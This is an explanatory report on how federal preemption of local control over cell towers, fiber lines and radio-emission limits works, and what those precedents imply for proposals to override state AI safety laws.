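# What past federal overrides of local infrastructure control imply for AI regulation

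## What does it mean for federal law to override state and local rules?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the U.S. Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's laws conflict. Congress has preempted state rules on airlines, drug labels and pension plans. Over several decades it has also limited what states, counties and towns may decide about physical infrastructure, chiefly cell towers, gas pipelines and electric power lines. Since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have sought to preempt state laws on artificial intelligence, including a few on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. The infrastructure overrides show what happened when the federal government took decisions away from states and localities,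 but they differ a good deal from one another, and some legal background is needed to tell which of them resemble the AI proposals.

### How a federal law displaces a state one

Lawyers sort preemption into three forms by how Congress makes its intention known. In express preemption, the statute explicitly displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to enforce laws relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services". The other two forms are implicit, and courts infer them from the structure and purpose of the federal law. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation covers a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, even matching ones, as with the registration of foreign nationals. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For instance, federal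 law forbade makers of generic drugs to change their approved labels, while one state's injury law in effect required stronger warnings, so the state law was preempted. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court used these examples to show that all three forms work the same way. Federal law restricts private parties or gives them a right, and it overrides state law that conflicts with it.

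A federal statute can displace more state law than its preemption clause covers, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) warn in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules barred certain lawsuits under state law, although the statute's preemption clause did not cover them. The presumption against preemption, a rule of interpretation, favors the states. Courts assume that Congress left alone the states' traditional power to protect health, safety and welfare unless it clearly meant otherwise. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have dropped it in express-preemption cases, while one has kept it for areas that states have historically regulated. A state defending an AI safety law against an express preemption clause therefore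 could not rely on the presumption.

### Floors, ceilings, moratoriums and savings clauses

A federal law that preempts state rules can leave the states a lot of power or almost none. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. The federal minimum wage and the Clean Air Act both work this way. Under the Clean Air Act, California and Connecticut have set air-quality standards stricter than the national ones, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*.

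Ceiling preemption forbids states from setting stricter rules than the federal government's. Where the federal rule also binds everyone, the result is one uniform standard. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how Congress preempted Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food. Less than a month after the requirement took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard.

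In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, Buzbee (2007) argues that a federal floor leaves state legislatures and courts free to add protection as they learn more, while a ceiling, which he calls a "unitary federal choice", places the whole decision in one institution at one time. If that institution has poor information, is too close to the industry, or never returns to the subject, nobody else may correct its decision. Advocates of free markets answer that this finality is the attraction, because manufacturers can plan around a rule that is the same in every state. Both sides describe the same mechanism, but they disagree about how likely the first federal answer is to be wrong or go out of date, a likelihood that varies by subject.

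Unlike a uniform federal standard, a moratorium bans state rules without replacing them, so it may leave companies accountable to nobody on the subject it covers. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of technology law, from nuclear power to food labels, and found that Congress typically supplies a federal replacement when it preempts state rules. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped new state taxes on internet access, is an exception. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* notes that the tax ban initially ran for only three years, compared with ten for the AI moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025.

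A savings clause is the part of a preemptive law that lists the state powers the law leaves intact. One common kind requires companies that obey the federal rule to meet their duties under state law as well. Another preserves an injured person's right to sue. A savings clause's effect depends greatly on its exact wording (Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, 2022), so much of the fighting over a preemption bill is about this text.

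### Siting authority and safety authority

People debating preemption often conflate siting authority with safety authority. Siting authority is the power to decide whether and where a facility may be built. Safety authority is the power to decide how a company must design, test and operate a facility or product.

Local governments have mostly held the authority over siting. In *Process Preemption in Federal Siting Regimes*, the land-use scholar Ashira Ostrow gives the practical reason. Land does not move, so a tower or a waste site affects its neighbors far more than anyone else, and local officials know those neighbors. But the people elsewhere who would benefit from the facility do not vote in the town, and if every town refuses, nobody gets the facility. On Ostrow's account, a federal override of siting makes local officials weigh the national interest. It also subsidizes the developer,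 who no longer has to win the neighbors over with payments, a smaller project or a different design.

Hardly any of that reasoning applies to safety authority. The usual case for federal safety rules is about expertise and scale. Fifty states would struggle to each recruit a staff of reactor engineers, and a manufacturer that sells the same product everywhere would prefer a single specification. Because the reasons differ, Congress can deal with the two powers in separate provisions and give them to separate agencies. A court then has to determine which of the two powers Congress meant to displace.

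Nuclear power shows that one level of government can set a project's safety standards while another can block the project. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, so a state may not set its own radiation-safety standards for a reactor. Yet in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed California to refuse new reactors on economic grounds. Congress could also do the reverse and require a state to allow a project while leaving the construction standards to the state.

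State AI safety laws exercise states' authority over safety and do not decide where anything is built. Evidence that a federal siting law sped up construction therefore applies only indirectly to them, but quite directly to disputes over where to put data centers.

### The range of siting regimes

Federal siting laws range from almost no override of state and local rules to nearly complete override. At the low end, Congress delegates the decision to the states. In the 1980s, for example, it made states responsible for choosing disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, either alone or in regional compacts.

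The next kind is process preemption, Ostrow's term for federal law that limits how localities decide but leaves the decision to them. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 takes this approach to cell towers. A town must act within a reasonable time, support a refusal with substantial evidence in a written record, and defend the refusal in federal court if the applicant sues. The time limit may be a shot clock, a federal deadline by which a state or locality must act on an application. Process preemption can also include floors and ceilings. Ostrow notes that the Act displaces local decisions that fall short of its minimum procedures and those that are more restrictive than it allows.

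Backstop siting goes further by letting the federal government approve a project, but only after a state has failed to approve it. Under a 2005 act of Congress, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has this power over large power lines in corridors that the Department of Energy designates.

Under the strongest kind of override, a federal body issues the permit and the state has no say in siting. Interstate gas pipelines come close to this, because a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission overrides most state and local siting rules and lets the pipeline company take private land. Congress went further with high-level nuclear waste than with pipelines, choosing the site itself at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

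### The limit in *Murphy*

Congress may override state law, but the anticommandeering doctrine bars it from giving orders to state governments. The doctrine is the main constitutional obstacle to a federal law that does nothing but ban state AI laws.

The doctrine took its modern form in *New York v. United States* (1992), which struck down a federal law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. *Murphy* extended the doctrine to federal laws that prohibit states from acting. The federal Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act made it unlawful for states to "authorize" sports betting, without making the betting itself a federal crime. In 2014 New Jersey repealed its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. The leagues argued that commandeering means forcing a state to act, and that this statute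 only told states what they must not do. The Court called that distinction "empty" because an order not to pass a law is still an order to a legislature. It also reasoned that such orders blur responsibility, since voters cannot tell whom to blame for a rule that their state keeps only because Congress requires it.

The leagues' fallback argument was that the statute was ordinary preemption. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a preemption provision must meet two requirements. First, it must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce. The Supremacy Clause is not such a power because it only determines which law prevails. Second, the provision must be best read as regulating private actors, whatever its wording. The airline statute is phrased as a command to states, but it meets this requirement because in substance it gives airlines a federal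 right to operate "subject only to certain (federal) constraints". The betting statute did not give anyone a right to take bets or prohibit anyone from taking them, so it could only be a command to the states.

Congress still has considerable latitude. The Congressional Research Service (2018) observed in its note on the case that Congress may allow states to regulate only if they conform to federal standards. Congress may also let states choose between running a federal program themselves and leaving it to a federal agency. It regulated surface coal mining this way, and backstop siting works similarly.

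A moratorium is harder to justify as preemption under *Murphy*. The 2025 House text would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, with exceptions, and it set no federal rule for AI companies. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that this was likely unconstitutional because the text did not purport to regulate private conduct. The airline clause, by contrast, was part of a comprehensive federal scheme. If freedom from state law counted as a federal right whenever Congress silenced the states, every command to a state would qualify as preemption and *Murphy*'s limit would have no effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins also read the case as requiring an associated federal scheme.

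In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs argues that a moratorium on state AI laws would be lawful, though he thinks it would be a bad idea. Preemption clauses often work by giving people a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state law, and he argues that an AI moratorium would do the same. Such a right needs no regulatory scheme behind it, in his view, just as First Amendment rights need none. He adds that courts already strike down some state laws for burdening interstate commerce even when Congress has not legislated, and that Congress can surely do the same by statute.

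Riggs has the stronger argument on one point. An AI moratorium would plainly make companies freer by stopping states from tightening their rules, whereas the betting statute stopped states from loosening theirs and freed no private person from anything. No court has had to decide whether the companies' freedom would be a right or a by-product, because Congress never enacted the House text. In practice, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Just Security accepts that Congress could satisfy *Murphy* with an explicit right to engage in certain activity, and Riggs advises drafters to write the ban as a private immunity from liability under state AI laws. So *Murphy* seems more likely to change the wording of a moratorium than to prevent one, and it poses little difficulty for a ceiling that comes with federal duties for AI companies.

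### What the state AI safety laws require

The chief state AI safety laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, which the laws usually define by training compute above 10^26 operations. They generally require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and some states add audits. Supporters of a federal override object less to any one duty than to the prospect of many versions of it; the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes President Trump's call for a single federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that model development is the part of AI best suited to national rules, though in September 2025 they found that the feared conflicts between states had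 not yet appeared. Opponents fear losing the only binding AI safety rules and getting little or nothing in return. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and President Trump then turned to an executive order against those laws (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation*, 2026). In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed three years of preemption, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late November the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

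## How did Congress limit local control over cell towers and telecom lines?

Three federal provisions restrict what states and localities may decide about telecommunications equipment. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 added two of them to the Communications Act. Section 332(c)(7) covers cell towers and antennas, and section 253 mainly concerns telephone and fiber lines and the public streets they run along. The third, section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012, covers upgrades to existing towers. All three limit siting authority, but none gives a federal agency the power to issue the permits. Since 2009 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, has interpreted these provisions more and more strictly against localities. Current disputes are largely about how much further it may go.

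### The 1996 rules for cell towers

An early draft of the 1996 Act would have preempted local zoning of cell towers, according to *Regulation of Wireless Communications Facilities Siting*. Congress instead enacted a paragraph headed "Preservation of local zoning authority", now in the U.S. Code's *Mobile services* section. Its opening clause preserves state and local authority over the placement, construction and modification of wireless facilities, subject to the limits in the rest of the paragraph. A town therefore keeps the zoning power its state gave it, and a carrier that wants to overturn a refusal must identify a specific limit the town broke.

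One limit is that a locality may not "unreasonably discriminate among providers of functionally equivalent services". Because this bans only unreasonable discrimination, courts have let towns treat two carriers' towers differently when the towers raise different visual or safety concerns, according to *The Siting of Wireless Communications Facilities*, an overview for Congress (Ruane, 2012).

A locality also may not prohibit wireless service, or regulate in a way that has "the effect of prohibiting" it. An outright ban on towers and zoning criteria that no carrier could meet both break this rule. A single rejected application usually does not. To challenge one under this rule, one federal appeals court required the carrier to show that further reasonable efforts were so likely to fail that it was "a waste of time even to try".

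The remaining limits are mostly procedural. A locality must act on an application "within a reasonable period of time", considering the nature and scope of the request. It must put any refusal in writing and support it with "substantial evidence contained in a written record". Courts take that to mean evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, which is not a demanding standard. Ruane lists refusals that courts upheld because a tower would have blocked the view from nearby homes or spoiled a scenic stretch of land. Vague dislike is not enough, however. In Mequon, Wisconsin, a carrier proposed to disguise its tower as a flagpole. It won because the only evidence against the tower came from a few residents who disliked poles in general but admitted that they had no objection to flagpoles.

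Another clause bars localities from regulating towers on the basis of radio emissions that comply with FCC limits. Anyone harmed by a decision, or by a failure to decide, may sue within 30 days, and the court must expedite the case. The injured party may also petition the FCC, but only in disputes about emissions. Cities later argued that Congress meant courts, not the FCC, to interpret the other provisions.

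These limits apply only to regulation, and other things can stop a tower. Kelley Drye's *Courts continue to strictly interpret the preemptive scope of tower siting rules* describes a case in which a city required voters to approve a tower. The court held that the limits did not apply, because voters do not have to follow any criteria and nobody can appeal their decision.

### One application, from filing to judgment

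A 2009 Ninth Circuit case from Anacortes, Washington, shows how the clauses work together. T-Mobile applied to the city to build a tower that would fill a gap in its coverage. Filing the application started the "reasonable period", which then had no fixed length. The city refused under its municipal code, and T-Mobile sued in federal court.

The trial judge found substantial evidence for the refusal under the city's own code, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The city would have won if the statute had required only a proper procedure. But T-Mobile also argued that the refusal effectively prohibited service. To succeed, it had to show that its coverage had a significant gap and that its proposal was the least intrusive way to fill it, and it did. The city then had to identify a feasible alternative and did not, so its refusal was unlawful.

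The city could have kept its influence over the site and design by offering a workable alternative, but it could not leave the gap unfilled. The 1996 Act therefore limits what localities can decide as well as how they decide it. The limit on what they can decide matters most when a town has no acceptable site to offer.

A carrier filing the same application today would have firmer procedural rights. The FCC has since set a number of days for the "reasonable period". The Supreme Court also held in *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015) that a locality must give its reasons at essentially the same time as its refusal, though it can give them in detailed meeting minutes. A carrier has 30 days to sue, and it needs the reasons to judge whether it should.

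### Lines, streets and upgrades

Section 253, titled *Removal of barriers to entry* in the U.S. Code, bars any state or local requirement that prohibits or effectively prohibits a company from providing telecommunications service. Two savings clauses limit this ban. Subsection (b) lets states protect public safety and welfare, service quality and consumers, as long as they treat competitors neutrally. Subsection (c) lets state and local governments manage public rights-of-way, the strips of public land along streets where companies lay cable, and charge "fair and reasonable compensation" for their use.

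Subsection (d) directs the FCC, after notice and comment, to preempt any requirement that violates subsection (a) or (b), but it does not mention subsection (c). Most fights over fiber concern digging permits and street fees, so the omission leaves real doubt about whether the FCC or the courts should settle them. It is also unclear whether section 253 covers broadband, because it protects only "telecommunications service". Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says* reports that a Minneapolis suburb urged the FCC to reject a broadband company's preemption request, arguing that under court rulings broadband is not a telecommunications service.

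Section 6409(a) takes away much more local discretion. A state or locality "may not deny, and shall approve" a request to add, remove or replace equipment on an existing tower or base station if the work does not substantially change its physical dimensions. Congress defined none of the key terms, so the FCC did in its 2014 rules, which it described in *Build America* (2025). A change is substantial if it exceeds set limits on height or width, requires digging outside the site, defeats the tower's camouflage or violates conditions the locality imposed earlier. A locality has 60 days to approve an eligible request. If it does not act in that time, the request counts as granted once the applicant notifies the locality.

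For these upgrades, the locality decides little beyond whether the request qualifies. Ostrow's term "process preemption" no longer fits well, because federal law dictates the outcome. However, the locality has normally approved the original tower, and the conditions it set then still count.

### How the FCC tightened the rules

In 2008 CTIA, the wireless carriers' trade association, complained to the FCC that some applications had waited more than two years. Carriers could sue a town for "failure to act" within a reasonable period, but they could not tell when a town had failed because that period was undefined. In November 2009 the FCC set deadlines, known as shot clocks, of 90 days for adding an antenna to an existing structure and 150 days for other applications. It rejected CTIA's request to treat applications as granted once the deadline passed. Instead, a carrier could go to court after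 the deadline, where the locality could still argue that it had needed the time. The FCC also ruled that a town may not refuse a carrier solely because another one already serves the area, a question on which appeals courts had disagreed.

Arlington, Texas, and other local governments, including Los Angeles and San Antonio, challenged the clocks. The City of Arlington's *Petition for Cert* disputed the FCC's jurisdiction to implement a paragraph about preserving local zoning. PCIA's *Merits amicus brief, City of Arlington, TX v. FCC*, filed for the wireless infrastructure industry, argued that the statute's silence on timing had allowed delays to persist. In 2013 the Supreme Court left the clocks in place, ruling 6–3 that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own jurisdiction.

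The FCC went further in its 2018 Small Cell Order. Small cells are compact, low-power antennas that carriers often mount on utility poles and street lights, and a carrier may need hundreds in one city. The order gave localities 60 days to decide on applications for small cells on existing structures and 90 days for those on new ones. It also limited fees to a reasonable approximation of the locality's costs and listed amounts that it would presume lawful, including $500 for an application covering up to five small cells and $270 a year for each one. The order also read "effect of prohibiting" more broadly. A local rule now violated the statute if it "materially inhibited" a carrier from providing or improving service, so a carrier no longer had to prove a gap in coverage as T-Mobile had done in Anacortes.

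In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the clocks, the fee limits and the broader reading. One of the three judges dissented on fees because the FCC had not adequately explained why every fee above cost would prohibit service. But the court struck down two limits on local aesthetic rules. The FCC had required design rules for small cells to be no more burdensome than those for other infrastructure, but Congress had barred only unreasonable discrimination between equivalent services. The FCC had also required the rules to be "objective", but had not adequately defined the term or justified the requirement.

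Congress did not amend the zoning provisions of section 332(c)(7) between 1996 and 2018, and the savings clause preserving local authority stayed in place. Yet a city that had once negotiated rent for its street lights could now recover only its costs. A savings clause can protect much less local authority when a federal agency interprets its exceptions, so a state reading one in an AI bill would want to know who will interpret it.

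The FCC's position has since weakened. Linebaugh and Holmes (2021), in *Stepping In*, wrote that the FCC has "the upper hand" in conflicts with states, provided it acts within its statutory authority. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), however, the Supreme Court ended the deference that *City of Arlington* had relied on. Courts must now determine the best reading of the statute for themselves. That same year, the Ninth Circuit upheld most of a 2020 FCC ruling on tower upgrades but sent back its definition of camouflage, holding that the FCC should have taken public comment first because the definition changed the 2014 rules.

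### Whether process preemption got towers built

Ostrow argues that the 1996 Act succeeded where both more and less federal control had failed. The number of cell towers rose from under 20,000 in 1995 to over 250,000 in 2010. The Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository, her example of full federal override, won final approval in 2002, but the federal government abandoned it in 2009 after continuous legal and political challenges. Her example of full delegation to the states is low-level radioactive waste, for which the state compacts had produced no new facilities when she wrote in 2011.

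Ostrow's explanation is that "local opposition, in contrast to local authority, cannot be preempted". Residents who can no longer vote on a project can still sue, lobby and elect people who will fight it. But leaving the decision entirely to local governments gives outsiders no voice. She thinks that when a town must give reasons that a court can review, its decisions become more consistent and easier for the losing side to accept.

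The tower figures are limited evidence that restricting local control led to more construction. They come from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, and cover the years in which the mobile phone went from an expensive business tool to something most American adults carried. Carriers would have built many towers under almost any siting law. The 1996 Act also opened telecommunications markets to competition, which gave companies another reason to build. And because the limits on localities took effect nationwide at once, there are no exempt American towns to use as a comparison.

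The effect of the Small Cell Order is also hard to isolate. The FCC cites CTIA figures showing that the number of small cells has grown by 110% since 2018 and that the number of operational cell sites of all kinds grew by 24% after that year's reforms. But demand for mobile data was also climbing steeply, and 22 states had adopted their own small-cell rules by April 2019. The federal order may well have helped, but these figures don't show whether it did or by how much.

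Ostrow concedes that waste sites are fundamentally different from towers and that process preemption alone would probably not overcome opposition to them. That difference could explain much of the contrast in outcomes. People who dislike the look of a tower usually want the signal, and a carrier that loses one site can often use another nearby. A waste repository offers its neighbors no such everyday benefit, and Yucca Mountain was a single site with no substitute. The compacts' record has improved slightly since 2011, because a low-level waste site opened in Andrews County, Texas, in 2012. Full override doesn't always fail either, since companies have built interstate gas pipelines under something close to it. The tower record shows that a country can build a national network while towns keep the first decision, although how much the federal limits contributed is unknown.

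### The argument over delay and fees

In its September 2025 proposal, the FCC asked whether it should extend the small-cell approach by acting against local rules that hold back full-size towers, including slow permits, high fees and aesthetic conditions. It also tried again to define camouflage. In June 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed similar rules for wireline infrastructure such as fiber. Under these rules, a locality that did not process an application within 120 days would be presumed to violate section 253. Fees could not exceed a reasonable approximation of the locality's direct costs, and localities could not add requirements because a telecommunications line might also carry other services.

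Industry objects to uncertainty as much as to delay. *Reply Comments Section 253 NOI* (2025), from INCOMPAS, a trade association of network companies, describes an Illinois fiber builder that sought permits in July 2025. In September the village said it required a master agreement first, and months later it had still not supplied one. In North Carolina, permits had been pending for several months with no confirmed timeline, which threatened a federally funded project with a December 2026 deadline. INCOMPAS's *Comments on Wireline Deployment NOI* (2025) had asked for decisions within 30 days, a quarter of the time the FCC later proposed. Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Industry Wants FCC to Cap Local Permitting Fees, Impose Shot Clocks* (2025) reports AT&T's argument that fees that look small individually can add up to a prohibitive total, and that carriers will invest where costs and timelines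 are predictable.

Localities reply that they are managing crowded streets with limited staff. The FCC had singled out Scottsdale, Arizona, where a carrier building a new site with a lot of equipment on the ground could owe as much as $30,000 a year for using the right-of-way. According to Broadband Breakfast, Scottsdale answered that wireless carriers paid it about $941,000 in fiscal 2025, out of nearly $1.2 billion in total revenue, and that the fees help it maintain more than 2,600 lane-miles of road. The fees are less than a tenth of one percent of revenue, so they are hardly evidence that the city relies on carriers for income. But that small share also suggests that a cap would do the city's budget little harm, and it does not address the complaint that $30,000 a year could make an individual site uneconomical.

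California's utility regulator objected too, but its concern was safety authority more than siting. It argued that towers have to keep working during wildfires and other disasters, and that many safety questions need case-by-case analysis. In the wireline proceeding, local governments also blamed the companies. Ars Technica's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Cities Across US Oppose Trump FCC Plan to Preempt Local Broadband Rules* (2026), mentions "permit-hoarding" by internet providers to keep competitors from building.

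Both sides rely mainly on examples they chose themselves. The Illinois and North Carolina cases show that serious delays occur, but not how often, or how many stem from incomplete applications. The localities' strongest point is that a uniform deadline treats a stalling town the same as one that has received several hundred applications at once. A presumption that a locality can rebut handles that problem better than automatic approval.

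Commissioner Anna Gomez voted to seek comment on the wireline plan but doubted that the FCC has the authority to adopt it (Gomez 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*). Subsection (d) of section 253 omits the rights-of-way powers preserved in subsection (c), and it provides for preempting a requirement that the FCC has found to violate the law. Gomez reads this as authority to act case by case and questions whether a general rule would survive *Loper Bright*. The objection is serious because the FCC can no longer count on the deference it enjoyed in 2013. *City of Portland* offers the FCC some support, since the Ninth Circuit accepted general fee limits under section 253, but it did so under the old standard. As of November 9, 2026, the FCC was still considering the plan, and industry and local governments were still "dug in on opposite sides" (Neenan 2026, *ISPs, Cities Still Miles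 Apart on Permitting*).

### The bill that stalled

The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026), H.R. 2289, would remove the doubt by writing the limits into statute. Localities would have 60 or 90 days to decide on small cells and 90 or 150 days for larger wireless facilities. If they missed the deadline, the request would be "deemed granted" as soon as the applicant notified them, and construction could begin without further approval. The deadline would cover all related permits, and a local freeze on applications would not suspend it. Fees could reflect only "actual and direct costs".

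Smaller wording changes in the bill would also matter. It would drop the word "unreasonable" from the ban on unreasonable discrimination, and it would bar localities from prohibiting the "improvement, or enhancement" of service as well as service itself. Localities could keep structural, safety and aesthetic standards if these were objective, reasonable and nondiscriminatory. This would restore a version of the "objective" test for aesthetics that the FCC failed to justify in *City of Portland*.

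Automatic approval was one of the localities' main objections. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Federal Update* argued that cities could no longer keep the public safe or control work in their own streets, and that the fee limit would make taxpayers subsidize private companies. The league also objected to moving disputes from local courts to the FCC in Washington. Supporters thought these fears were exaggerated. Representative Julie Fedorchak, a former utility regulator, said there were "a lot fewer problems" with local jurisdiction than the groups believed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Local Orgs Happy to See Broadband Permitting Bill Stalled* (2026).

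The House commerce committee approved the bill 26–24 on party lines in December 2025. The Rules Committee was due to take it up on April 20, 2026, but pulled it after local governments contacted their representatives. Republicans held the House by five votes, so a few defections would have defeated the bill, and the Minnesota league says it lacked the votes to pass. *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Representative Buddy Carter, conceded on December 1 that it would not pass this session.

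The same day, the House passed a broad permitting package and sent it to President Trump (Neenan, *House Passes Permitting Package*, 2026). The Senate had approved it 62–33 in November. Its broadband provision would exempt some federally funded wireline projects from federal environmental review, and summaries of the package describe no shot clocks or fee caps for localities (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill*, 2026).

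## What happened to radio-emission limits once localities could not set them?

The 1996 zoning paragraph mostly leaves decisions about cell towers with the town, subject to conditions. But under clause (iv) of section 332(c)(7)(B), no state or local government may regulate where or how a company builds a wireless facility "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if the facility complies with the FCC's emission rules. A town may refuse a compliant tower because it would loom over a historic street, but not because the neighbors fear its radiation. Knox Planning, a local planning office, concludes in *Wireless Towers* that local agencies have no authority to make any siting decision on that ground.

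Localities therefore kept much of their siting authority but lost this part of their safety authority entirely. The clause is ceiling preemption paired with a federal standard, since the same Act gave the FCC 180 days to issue emission rules. It also protects the statutory paragraph's other limits on localities, because a town could otherwise set an emission limit that no antenna would meet and so keep out towers it may not ban outright.

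Opponents tried to narrow the clause and failed. Some argued that "environmental effects" did not include effects on human health. The Department of Justice opposed them in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2000), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The clause mentions building and modifying a facility but not operating one, yet according to the appeals court opinion in the same dispute, published by FindLaw, the FCC kept exclusive control over operation too. The clause doesn't mention phones either, but in *Farina v. Nokia* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the FCC's limits implicitly barred a state-law suit over phone radiation.

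### The 1996 limits and the international ones

Unlike X-rays, radio waves carry too little energy to strip electrons from atoms, but strong ones can heat body tissue much as a microwave oven heats food. The 1996 limits protect people from that heating. The FCC took these limits from standards that engineering and radiation-protection bodies had already written.

For phones, the FCC limits the specific absorption rate, which is the power each kilogram of tissue absorbs. For towers, it mainly limits power density, the radio power passing through each square centimeter of space where people may be. The rules cover emissions from a tower's antennas "in combination with other sources", according to the FCC's *RF Safety Program* page, so the owner must consider more than its own antennas.

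The usual international comparison is with the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body whose guidelines many countries follow. It last revised them in 2020.

| Exposure of the general public | FCC limit | ICNIRP guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Phone against the head or torso | 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over 1 gram of tissue | 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over 10 grams |
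| Whole body | 0.08 watts per kilogram | 0.08 watts per kilogram |
| Antenna at 900 megahertz | 0.6 milliwatts per square centimeter | 0.45 milliwatts per square centimeter |
| Antenna above 2,000 megahertz | 1 milliwatt per square centimeter | 1 milliwatt per square centimeter |

The US limit for phones is stricter than ICNIRP's because the number is lower and exposure is averaged over a single gram, which makes a small hot spot less likely to be averaged out. For antennas, the two sets of limits match at higher frequencies, but the US limit is about a third looser at the lower frequencies that carriers also use. By this comparison, the US limits are not lax. But ICNIRP also based its guidelines on heating, so the agreement does not answer critics who think weaker radiation causes harm in some other way.

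### The evidence on harm below the limits

The main health agencies have not found that exposure below the limits harms people. In July 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that research had not shown that using mobile phones harms health, though more research might improve understanding. CTIA quoted the passage in Cablefax. In 2018 the head of the Food and Drug Administration's device center said the evidence as a whole did not support the conclusion that exposure at or below the limits harms people.

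The evidence on cancer is less clear. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies radio-frequency radiation as "possibly carcinogenic" because it found limited evidence in both humans and animals. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program found that phone radiation may cause cancer in rodents, and Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported increases in certain rodent tumors. The FCC replied that the program had exposed the animals' whole bodies to radiation, at higher levels and for longer than people experience under its rules. ICNIRP reviewed both studies and concluded that they were too inconsistent to count as evidence that the radiation causes cancer.

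Studies of other effects, such as those on memory or sperm, are also hard to interpret. Judge Karen Henderson examined several of them in her partial dissent from the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the main court ruling on the limits. One review listed 31 human studies that found no significant effect on behavior and 20 that found one, and at least four of the 20 found an improvement. A study of adolescents' memory described its own results as inconclusive.

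Some scientists still want tighter limits. In May 2026 a group of them wrote to congressional leaders and the FCC about a new paper by Melnick and Moskowitz, according to North Texas e-News. Melnick and Moskowitz argue that the limits do not account for the cancer and reproductive risks seen in animal experiments. This does not establish that exposure below the limits harms people, but it gives the FCC a reason to respond, particularly because the agency last set its limits before most Americans owned a mobile phone.

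### The review that ended without reasons

GAO's 2012 report also recommended that the FCC reassess its exposure limit and its phone tests. In March 2013 the FCC opened an inquiry. It acknowledged that wireless devices had become far more common, and that one of the engineering bodies behind the 1996 limits had substantially revised its own standard in 2006. The FCC asked whether the limits suited children, whether consumers needed better information and whether it should require extra precautions. It also asked about its phone test, which allows a gap of up to 2.5 centimeters between the phone and a mannequin's body.

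In December 2019, nearly seven years after opening the inquiry, the FCC closed it and changed nothing.

Environmental Health Trust, a group that considers wireless radiation harmful, and several other groups and individuals challenged the decision in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Courts rarely overturn an agency's refusal to write new rules. All three judges agreed that the FCC deserved a high degree of deference, but two of them found its explanation inadequate.

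The FCC had relied on three FDA statements. In them, the FDA said it had looked at the evidence and saw no problem, but it did not explain how it had weighed contrary studies. The third statement concerned only a cancer study. The FCC added that no health agency had called for stricter limits. The D.C. Circuit replied that an agency's silence does not show whether it considered the evidence. The Interior Department had raised concerns, writing that the limits rested on a heating criterion "nearly 30 years out of date" and that weaker radiation from towers might harm migratory birds. The FCC never mentioned those concerns.

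The gap also undermined the FCC's other conclusions. The agency had defended the phone test by pointing to a large safety margin, so even a phone that exceeded the limit in ordinary use would be safe. That argument works only if exposure below the limit is harmless, and the FCC had given reasons to believe this only in the case of cancer.

The court accepted the FCC's explanation on cancer but ordered it to give reasons on everything else, and specifically to address children, long-term exposure, newer technology and the environment. The judges took "no position in the scientific debate" and did not find the limits unsafe, and the limits stayed in force.

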